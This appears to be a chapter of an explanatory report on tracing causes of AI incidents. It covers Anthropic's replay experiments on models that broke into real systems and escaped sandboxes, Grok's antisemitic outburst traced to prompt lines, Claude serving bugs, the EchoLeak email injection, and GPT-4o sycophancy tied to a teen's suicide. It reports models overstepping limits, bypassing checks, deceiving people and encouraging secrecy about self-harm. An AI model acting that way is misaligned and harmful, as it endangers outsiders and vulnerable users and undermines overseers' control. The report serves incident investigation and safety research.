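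Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 record, adding evidence that the internet was real just before the point where the model committed to publishing its package. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Adding such evidence at an earlier point also made no significant difference to its actions. Whether the model wrote that its target might be real therefore had little to do with whether it went ahead, which is hard to reconcile with the July explanation that it attacked because it believed everything was simulated.

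Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet worked. When Anthropic inserted one, the model never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model never stopped without a reminder. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the context, in 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model carries on because its context is full of its own earlier steps.

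This casts some doubt on a remedy Anthropic proposed in July, when it thought a prompt with clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. An instruction that loses half its effect in three turns may not keep working through a run of nearly 2,000 actions. However, Anthropic tested the reminder on a model that was already misbehaving, and a limit set at the start might prevent the momentum from building.

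### Opus 4.7 and the assumption of permission

The experiment on Opus 4.7 is the clearest example of isolating a factor. The model's reasoning openly described its target as a real website with real users, so Anthropic had two candidate explanations for the attack. The model may not have taken the target's reality seriously enough, or it may have assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Each edit to the record addresses one of these explanations.

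| Change to the record | Only read pages or data | Took more intrusive action | Acted against the real target, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Registration record showing a business several years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Banner on the company's system forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The published percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition, which would mean the first two rows differ by a single replay. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, as expected if the model already believed it was. This row also serves as a control, showing that inserting new text does not by itself deter the model. The banner cut the attack rate by two-thirds, and the operator's note reduced it to zero.

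So the attack depended on the model's assumption that it had permission, which it seldom examined. It raised the question of ownership or authority in its reasoning in just 1.5% of replays. When a banner forbade access, the model may have stopped because it learned that it lacked permission, or because it tends to obey the most recent prohibition it has read. An edit stating neutrally that the company had never heard of the exercise would help to separate these explanations.

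Resampling also has more general weaknesses. The edits and invented replies may look unnatural to the model, and a replay that starts halfway through an attack inherits everything the model has already done. Anthropic also relied on models to grade the results and could not check them all by hand. It trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. For finding causes, however, resampling seems more reliable. The models' own accounts misled Anthropic in July, and a badly calibrated grader affects edited and unedited replays alike, so a difference as large as 69% against 23% is hard to dismiss.

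### The same situation with a different model

Mark Hood found GM's fault by comparing an old ignition switch with a new one. Anthropic made a similar comparison between models. It took the record up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package, and had nine models, including Mythos 5, write the next turn. Mythos 5 held back from publishing in about 23% of replays. Each of the other models held back in more than half, and Opus 5, a later model, did so in all of them.

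That looks like a disposition specific to Mythos 5, but the models' ranking changes with the situation. When Opus 5 was given the internal research model's record, it almost never held back. The replays also cover only one turn and put a model in the unusual position of continuing someone else's attack.

Anthropic therefore built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise that could be solved only by going outside its stated scope, and ran each model through it 150 times from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The rate fell to 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. Progress was not steady across generations, however, as some older models had even lower rates, including Opus 4.6 at 21% and Opus 4.7 at 22%.

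These figures don't estimate how often the models would misbehave in real use, because the program that ran the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often a user's task is impossible in this way. The environment was also simulated, which confounds the results. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where their reasoning correctly described the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people it dealt with as bots or actors.

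The disposition does not seem limited to hacking exercises. In ordinary programming tasks that a model could not finish inside its sandbox (the isolated environment it was supposed to stay in), Mythos 5 tried to get out in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

### Looking for a cause in training

Showing that Mythos 5 has a disposition doesn't explain how the model acquired it. Anthropic looked for the cause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces some of its outputs based on a score. Developers call each task, together with its scoring, a training environment.

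Biased reasoning became less common as training went on, which suggests that training did not reward it. Anthropic's classifiers flagged mild forms, such as arguing around a rule that the model had just acknowledged, in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late in training. In a rarer pattern that looks more like the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 justified a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that a website was only simulated. This happened in about 0.025% of episodes. The websites were simulated, and in some of the tasks a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. This pattern also declined during training, though it remained more common in Mythos 5 than in most other recent models. Anthropic suggests that a model trained largely in simulations may tend to conclude that it is in one.

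In August Anthropic had proposed more broadly that flawed environments that reward cheating contribute heavily to misaligned behaviour. It had deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible, and the model would then break out of its sandbox in simulations. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, a variant of Opus 4.8 trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs. This is evidence of general causation but not of specific causation for Mythos 5, which never attacked in that simulation.

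The most specific lead is Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 before its release. The first was trained with early examples of alignment environments, which teach a model to respect limits, for instance by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only if it accepts failure. The second was trained without them and was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests at the time, but the difference was within the variation previously seen between training runs. Staff found the second version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the alignment environments made a model lazy. Anthropic released the second version.

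Anthropic now calls leaving out the alignment environments a mistake based on imperfect information. Part of the evidence comes from a later experiment, in which Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved midway through training, and added more alignment environments. It then scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with more alignment environments about 2.8.

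This experiment was the closest the investigation came to replacing a faulty part and running the machine again. It is good evidence that such training reduces biased reasoning, but it does not show that the unreleased version would have left PyPI alone. The experiment used a broader set of environments than Anthropic had ready at the time and measured reasoning in simulations rather than break-ins.

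Biased reasoning alone probably cannot explain why Mythos 5 stands out, either. Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 on the same scale, yet took severely harmful actions about a quarter as often in the capture-the-flag simulation. Recklessness may account for the difference, or Mythos 5 may persist longer when a task is impossible. Anthropic says it found no single root cause. It can still change the mix of training environments and measure whether the behaviour becomes rarer, without knowing which environments produced it.

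### Searching 481 million records

Just as GM had to work out which cars contained the weak switch, Anthropic had to work out which other sessions had ended in a break-in, and its first attempt also missed some. In July it reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The AI agent it used to find those runs had overlooked a set that had also been online. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering records for outside investigators, and the fourth incident was among the missing runs.

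Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records from security tests, other evaluations, training and agents' logs. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, or roughly 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as serious. This result depends on how well Claude can recognise a real break-in from its record, which is a concern given how Mythos 5 interpreted its own evidence.

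For its recall, GM looked for units with a defect, whether or not they had hurt anyone, while Anthropic scanned for harm that had already happened. Anthropic defined its search by internet access. This criterion suits the configuration error, because an environment with an open connection is like a defective unit and can be fixed by closing the connection. It does not suit the disposition, because a recall for the disposition would have to cover every deployment of Mythos 5.

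### Model forensics and outside investigators

Researchers have begun to call this kind of inquiry model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the subject, distinguishes misalignment, where a model knowingly violates the user's intent, from a mistake, where it does harm without realising. The remedy depends on which one occurred. A simple block on dangerous commands may be enough for a confused model, but a model that is deliberately evading control would look for a way round it.

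The essay lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more benign explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. The models were confused about which of two instructions took priority, and the behaviour, which had looked like self-preservation, disappeared once the researchers clarified this.

The researchers recommend reading many records, forming hypotheses about the motive and testing what each one predicts. In one case, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to some code and save its work. Existing errors in the code blocked the save, and in 13% of runs the model bypassed the check against its instructions. If it was avoiding effort, it should bypass the check less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it was hiding misconduct, it should prefer a narrow review that would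 miss the bypass, but it showed no such preference. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They added that a missing effect proves little, because the model may have recognised the test.

They also warn that an edit may change something besides the intended factor, or remove the factor only partly. If two factors are each enough to produce the behaviour, removing either one alone has no effect, so neither appears to be a cause.

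Opus 4.7's attack looks more like a mistake under the essay's definition, since the model apparently assumed it had permission. Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It acknowledged possible harm around the time it chose its plan, but Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Anthropic calls the behaviour misaligned in a broader sense, which includes a model failing to check when it should have.

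All of this requires an incident that researchers can replay. They need at least the full message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time, and even these may not be enough if the model used live websites that have since changed. Logs can also be unreliable. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents in another 2026 incident had altered some of their own records. Anthropic saw no attempt by Claude to conceal what it had done. It published the Mythos 5 record, so anyone can check its interpretation of the chain of thought, but repeating the replays requires access to the model.

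METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a framework for outside investigations on 28 July 2026, two days before Anthropic disclosed the break-ins. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, its questions fall into two groups. Some are about the behaviour:

- Which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards?
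- How did the agent's reasoning develop during the incident?
- Did the agent deceive people, or did several copies collude?
- Would it have done something worse in other circumstances?

The other questions are about causes. METR wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would reliably deal with the cause. To find out, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally, they could also have a model retrained without part of its data to see whether the behaviour goes away. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

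Unlike an accident board, METR cannot compel anyone to cooperate, so its access and what it may publish depend on an agreement with the company. For the Claude incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR wide-ranging access, including to records from outside the incident period, and to let employees share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. Irregular was conducting its own investigation in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

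The terms of other inquiries have varied. For the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days without payment, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Anthropic could veto Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), although it removed nothing, and the reviewers expected different terms in future. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR was free to say so. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need the same access as employees, partly because serious problems can arise long before a model is ready for release.

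METR's list of updates, which runs to 5 November 2026, includes no report on the Claude incidents. Until METR publishes one, the evidence for a disposition in Mythos 5 comes mainly from experiments that Anthropic, its developer, designed, ran and graded. Anthropic's September findings are somewhat easier to believe than its July ones because they were less flattering to its models.

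## How faults in Grok and other AI systems were traced to prompts and surrounding software

Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's reckless behaviour. Other AI failures have had causes as definite as GM's short plunger, such as a line in a prompt or a bug that erased a model's earlier reasoning. Engineers can look for these causes by reading the prompts and software around a model and checking the dated history of changes to them.

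### Sixteen hours of outdated instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the language model Grok and runs a bot, @grok, that replies to users on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 the bot posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI explained the episode in a statement that Friday night, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). A Dutch web page, *groks instructies*, reproduces the statement.

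According to xAI, the trouble began at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, when an update to code that runs before the bot unexpectedly added 11 outdated instructions to the model's input. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning, and xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 pm, some 16 hours after the update.

To find the responsible lines, xAI used ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see whether its behaviour changes. It named three lines:

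- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

xAI concluded that these lines had led the bot to put engaging the user ahead of its core values, and to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread. It deleted the whole set, rewrote the surrounding system and added monitoring and pre-release checks. It also simulated the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies, to confirm that they no longer did.

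xAI's evidence is good but limited. The behaviour followed a change with a known date, and xAI could test the suspect text line by line. But xAI gave no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether one line alone was enough to cause it, or how many times xAI replayed each thread.

Journalists had suspected a different line, an instruction in Grok's published system prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI had added it over the preceding weekend, and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the outburst appeared to stem from it. xAI evidently disagreed. Within days of the repair, its published prompt for the new Grok 4 model contained the same instruction, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*.

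xAI had started publishing its prompts because of an earlier incident. In May 2025 Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" and promised to post its system prompts publicly, according to *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update*, an NBC News report. An employee had added the text without approval. Publication apparently did not help much in July, because outdated code was adding instructions that reporters had not found in the published prompt. GM's investigators had a similar problem when they relied on a part number that did not reveal a changed switch.

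### Whether the model was at fault

xAI described the faulty code as "independent of the underlying language model" and said that the problem did not reach any other service running on a Grok model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *No, Grok, No*, a blog post from the day after the outburst, also relays reports that Grok behaved normally in its private chat tab. The added instructions were therefore very probably a but-for cause.

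An instruction to reflect a post's tone does not fully explain Grok's praise of Hitler, because it produces such praise only in a model disposed to respond that way. Another model might have copied the slang without the hatred. Musk described something like this disposition on 9 July, when he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* reports that xAI's first statement had also promised to "update the model where training could be improved".

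xAI called the instructions deprecated, which implies that it had once used them on purpose. If Grok ran on them for long without such an outburst, something else must have changed by July, perhaps the model or the rest of the prompt. Mowshowitz also collected replies about Jewish executives in Hollywood that seem to predate the 7 July update. If they do, the update cannot explain them.

Fixing a fault by changing a prompt does not prove that the prompt was the root cause. In 2026 OpenAI investigated why its models mentioned goblins so often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that these mentions rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of a "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the habit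 spread from it to other modes.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. As the company explains in *Where the goblins came from*, it added an instruction to its coding tool to keep that model from mentioning goblins. The prompt could suppress the habit even though the root cause was in the training.

Grok 4 had two comparable faults. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that it had no opinions and searched for what Musk or xAI had said, according to an xAI statement that Willison (2025) quotes. When a user asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI again dealt with both by changing the prompt.

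In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations with Grok between March and October 2025. Software flagged 366 of Grok's replies, about 0.09%, as toxic. In most of these, Grok was playing a character at a user's request or copying a user's hostile tone. One insulting, profane reply refers to 17 March as "today", so Grok could produce such language months before the July update. But its instructions at the time may also have encouraged this language, so the data can't be used to determine how much of it came from the model.

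The data are also a poor guide to 8 July, the day of the antisemitic posts. The software flagged no attacks on people's identity in the whole seven months, including that day. X had been deleting the worst replies, so the researchers warn that their count is a lower bound.

New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok, using system prompts from different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, changes to the prompt had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though answers on some social topics still leaned left. A business version without those instructions was more neutral. This is strong evidence that prompts can shift Grok's politics, but it doesn't show whether the same prompts would have shifted another model as far.

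Mowshowitz was "very confident" that adding the line reporters had first suspected to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused similar behavior to Grok's, and he suspected that xAI had retrained the model. He did not test the idea, and xAI later blamed different lines. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, judged that training, instructions and the material Grok drew on had all likely contributed.

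### Dividing the effect between prompt and model

An experiment could test the claim about the model. Researchers would repeatedly replay the threads that set off the bad replies, using Grok and another company's model, each with and without the 11 added instructions. Reviewers would then count the replies containing hate speech without knowing which model or instructions produced them.

Nobody at xAI has reported such a comparison, so the percentages in this table are **invented** to show how the reasoning works.

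| Replies with hate speech (invented figures) | Old prompt | New prompt, with the 11 added lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another model | 1% | 3% |
| Grok | 2% | 30% |

With these figures, the added lines and the model would both be but-for causes of most of the hate speech. Removing the lines cuts the rate from 30% to 2%, and replacing Grok cuts it to 3%.

The split of blame between the prompt and the model depends on which one the researchers change first. The rate is 29 percentage points higher for Grok with the new prompt than for the other model with the old one. If the researchers change the prompt first, the rate rises by 2 points, and changing the model then adds 27. If they change the model first, the rate rises by 1 point, and changing the prompt then adds 28.

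The reason is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. The interaction is 30 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 26 points, which appear only when Grok is combined with the added lines. An analyst could split those points equally, bringing the prompt's total to 15 points and the model's to 14, but this split is a convention that no experiment could confirm. Without an interaction, Grok's rate with the new prompt would be 4%, and each factor would have the same effect whichever was changed first.

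The results would support xAI more clearly if the other model also reached 30% with the new prompt. The added lines would then be enough to corrupt an ordinary model, and there would be no need to assume that Grok had a special disposition. The result would still depend on which model the researchers chose for comparison. They would also need to vary the threads, since Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references were unprompted by users.

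xAI controlled both Grok's prompt and its model, so dividing the fault between them matters mainly for choosing a repair. The division matters more when an operator writes the prompt for another company's model. With the invented figures, the developer could correctly say that its model almost never produces hate speech with an ordinary prompt, and the operator could correctly reply that its prompt is almost harmless with another model.

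Experiments show how much the shares depend on what researchers measure. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten different prompts, and ran each combination of model and prompt 100 times.

| Source of variation | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
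| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Choice of prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12% | About 11% |
| Repeated runs of the same model and prompt | 11% | 34% |

These shares describe variation across one set of models and prompts, and a different set would give different shares. A 36% share for the prompt does not mean that the prompt was 36% responsible for a particular incident. Each condition also needs more than one run because, as the last row shows, chance alone can make two prompts look different.

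### Faults in the software that runs a model

A model can also give bad answers when its weights and prompt are sound. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's servers intermittently degraded Claude's responses, as the company explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

| Fault | Start | Effect | Requests or models affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Poorer answers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
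| Wrong settings on some servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| A bug in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for chips | 25–26 August | Software sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests |

The routing fault became much worse on 29 August, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests among its servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some got a long run of poor answers because the system tended to send their later messages to the same place, while others noticed nothing. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

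Because the three faults overlapped, users' complaints did not indicate a single cause. Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported as feedback. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect the increase with the change made that day.

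The compiler bug was especially hard to catch. Anthropic's software used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely next words before drawing one at random, and the bug sometimes made that method return completely wrong results. The errors could depend on which operations had run just before, or on whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until Anthropic removed the workaround in August, believing it had fixed the root cause.

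Engineers eventually reproduced the bug in a short program that gave wrong results on the specialised chips and correct ones on an ordinary processor. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but it reversed the change there too as a precaution.

These faults resemble manufacturing defects because some servers fell short of Anthropic's standard that users should get the same quality from every type of chip. The company could use date, model and platform to describe the affected population, much as a carmaker uses build dates.

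In April 2026 Anthropic published a similar account of Claude Code, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Users had complained for weeks that the coding tool was getting worse, and the company traced the complaints to three changes:

1. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning, to stop long delays. It reversed this on 7 April.
2. On 26 March it released a feature meant to clear a model's old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
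3. On 16 April it told the models to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in a final answer. It withdrew this on 20 April because it had hurt the quality of the code.

Only the memory bug departed from the intended design. Lowering the default was a deliberate trade-off that Anthropic later judged wrong, and the word limits worked as written but had a side effect. None of the three changes altered the models' weights, and developers who used the same models directly, without Claude Code, were unaffected.

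The memory bug took more than a week to confirm because two unrelated experiments hid it in Anthropic's own copies. Anthropic found the effect of the word limits by removing lines from the prompt, as xAI had done, but it also reported the size of the effect, a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The similar drops give no sign that the prompt's effect depended on the model, though the comparison covers only two models from one developer.

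Users had independent evidence of the decline. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ (2026) reports that the symptoms closely match Anthropic's account, though that account does not confirm every claim. Session files can show that a tool's behaviour has changed, but linking the change to its cause also requires the company's record of its updates.

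### The records investigators need

Ezell and colleagues designed their framework of system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors to help investigators turn an incident into hypotheses they can test against records. In the Grok case, the added instructions and the code that inserted them were system factors. The hostile threads were contextual factors. The cognitive error came last, when the model prioritized matching a user's tone over refusing.

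The framework sorts cognitive errors by the step at which they occur: observation, understanding, decision-making or action. An agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, misunderstand what a subscription involves, choose an insecure form or leave out error handling. These labels describe visible mistakes and don't imply that a model thinks like a person. They can help investigators notice a pattern across incidents, but they don't explain why a model made the mistake.

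Ezell and colleagues group the necessary records into three kinds. The right-hand column of this table applies them to Grok.

| Records | Contents | Use in the Grok case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside material, reasoning, outputs and times, for the model and for each part of the scaffold | Show the exact text the model received, including the added lines |
| System documentation and access | Model version, settings, change logs, and a way to run the system again | Date the update and allow a comparison with another model |
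| Tool information | Tool versions, permissions, errors, and what each tool returned | Show which posts and web pages the bot had retrieved |

They give EchoLeak as an example of what happens without such records. Security researchers found this weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal private data. One can infer from public information that the scaffold failed to filter the email. But the model may have misidentified the attacker's text as the user's request, or identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. Determining which happened would require at least the model's reasoning record.

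The framework would include only edited logs in incident reports to protect users' privacy, and companies would keep the full logs for investigators. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with some business customers to store nothing. Thirty days may be too short to catch a subtle fault. Claude's routing bug began on 5 August 2025, and Anthropic did not start investigating until late August.

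### Finding the faulty step automatically

Some AI systems consist of several agents that pass work to one another, and the record of a failed job may contain hundreds of messages. Researchers are trying to automate the search for the mistake that caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines that mistake as the earliest step whose error causes the system to fail. Step accuracy is the share of failures in which a method picks exactly that step. Agent accuracy is more lenient because the method only has to identify the right agent.

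Much of this work uses Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues released in 2025. It has 184 records of failed jobs, 126 from automatically generated teams of agents and 58 from a hand-built system. Human experts discussed each record until they agreed on which agent and step were responsible, according to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026). Zhang and colleagues tried having a language model find the responsible agent and step by reading the whole record at once, by going through it step by step, and by repeatedly halving the part to be searched.

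In October 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reported that its method, EMFA, had the best step accuracy of the methods it compared on both parts of the benchmark. EMFA models how an early error spreads to later steps. Step accuracy was still far below agent accuracy for every method. For example, a language model that screened the records found the right agent in 53% of the hand-built system's failures but the right step in only 19% (11 of 58). For the automatically generated teams, the figures were 42% and 29%.

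Expert labels are judgements about cause. Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark with 12,326 failed runs, uses deliberately inserted errors instead. Its builders insert an error into a successful run and keep the case only if the run then fails, according to *ReCast* (2026). This makes the inserted error a but-for cause of the failure. Artificial errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so *BLADE* (2026) tests methods on both kinds. It also withholds the correct answer to the task, which an investigator of a real failure may not have.

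Researchers also disagree about which step to look for. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) focuses on the point at which failure becomes inevitable because every feasible continuation fails. This can come much later than the first mistake. In the PocketOS incident, the agent arguably went wrong when it took a token from an unrelated file, but it could still have stopped before sending the delete command.

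Even a perfect method of this kind would cover only part of an investigation. In the PocketOS case, it would identify the agent's mistaken step but not the token's excessive permissions or the missing delay.

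## How ChatGPT was blamed for users' deaths

In the Grok and Claude Code cases, the same records showed both the fault and its effect. When someone dies by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, the records contain only the conversation, and the person may have had other reasons to despair. Families have sued OpenAI over such deaths, and many blame its model GPT-4o. OpenAI had already traced one fault in that model, a period of excessive flattery in April 2025, and critics sometimes use that fault to explain the deaths.

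### The update that pleased users too much

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its chat models. Staff first train a base model on examples of ideal answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's own answers. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

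OpenAI's April update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal can favour agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

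OpenAI had three chances to catch this before release:

- **Automated tests** looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that they liked the new model. That was weak reassurance, because the trial measured approval and so did the new reward signal. A model that had learned to please people would pass.
- **Expert testers** had the best evidence. Some of them said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

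The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, likened OpenAI's account to a good post-mortem of a server outage. But engineers who explain an outage can often reproduce it, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal to see whether the flattery went away. The update as a whole almost certainly caused the flattery, which began when the update was released, but the signal is only a plausible cause.

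### Withdrawing a model compared with recalling a car

OpenAI's rollback was much faster than a car recall. GM had to find its weak switches one car at a time and rely on owners to visit a dealer. OpenAI replaced the model on its own servers, and every ChatGPT user had the older version within about a day, whether or not they knew anything was wrong.

A recall usually replaces a defective part with one that meets the specification. OpenAI instead went back to an earlier version it already knew, and had no measurement showing that this version didn't have a milder form of the same tendency. The rollback also could not undo conversations that had already influenced someone.

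OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers within days because so many users objected. It retired the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Some of those users were deeply attached to it. Such protests would be expected if GPT-4o fostered dependence, as the families allege, whereas drivers seldom fight to keep a faulty ignition switch.

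GPT-4o's retirement was not a recall in the legal sense. OpenAI presented it as the end of an old product and did not concede a defect, so the retirement is poor evidence that the model was defective. Retiring GPT-4o also could not protect anyone from a fault that the newer models share.

### Adam Raine's conversations

Adam Raine, a Californian schoolboy, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for homework. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), attributes his death to "deliberate design choices" and not to a malfunction. They name several features of GPT-4o:

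- a memory, on by default, that stored personal details and used them to shape later answers;
- human-like language and expressions of empathy;
- sycophancy, even towards a user in crisis;
- a tendency to prolong conversations;
- no mechanism that ended conversations about self-harm, although ChatGPT would refuse a request for the text of a copyrighted book.

The last of these is the easiest to test as a design defect, because it comes with a safer alternative. If OpenAI could make the model reliably refuse requests for copyrighted text, it could presumably have done more about conversations involving suicide. But copyright is a simpler problem, because refusing to reproduce a book does the user little harm, while cutting off someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts might leave them with nobody to talk to.

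The complaint also cites figures that the family attributes to OpenAI's monitoring. The software flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March. A photograph he sent on his last night showed clear signs of danger, but the software gave it a self-harm score of zero.

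These figures are good evidence that the danger was detectable, but weaker evidence of how the model affected Adam. The family reports that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times, but that count apparently doesn't distinguish encouraging suicide from naming a suicide hotline. An increase in flagged messages could also reflect an illness that would have worsened without ChatGPT.

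The content of particular replies matters more. According to the complaint, the model told Adam that it was wise, for now, to avoid telling his mother about his pain. When he wrote that he wanted his family to notice a warning sign and stop him, it urged him to keep the sign hidden. It also offered to help with a farewell letter and gave him information about methods. The replies about his family were a but-for cause of his death if he would otherwise have let someone find out and that person would have intervened. His own words give some support to the first condition. The second is a guess about his family that most jurors would probably accept.

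### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", as Claims Journal (2025) reported. It made three main arguments.

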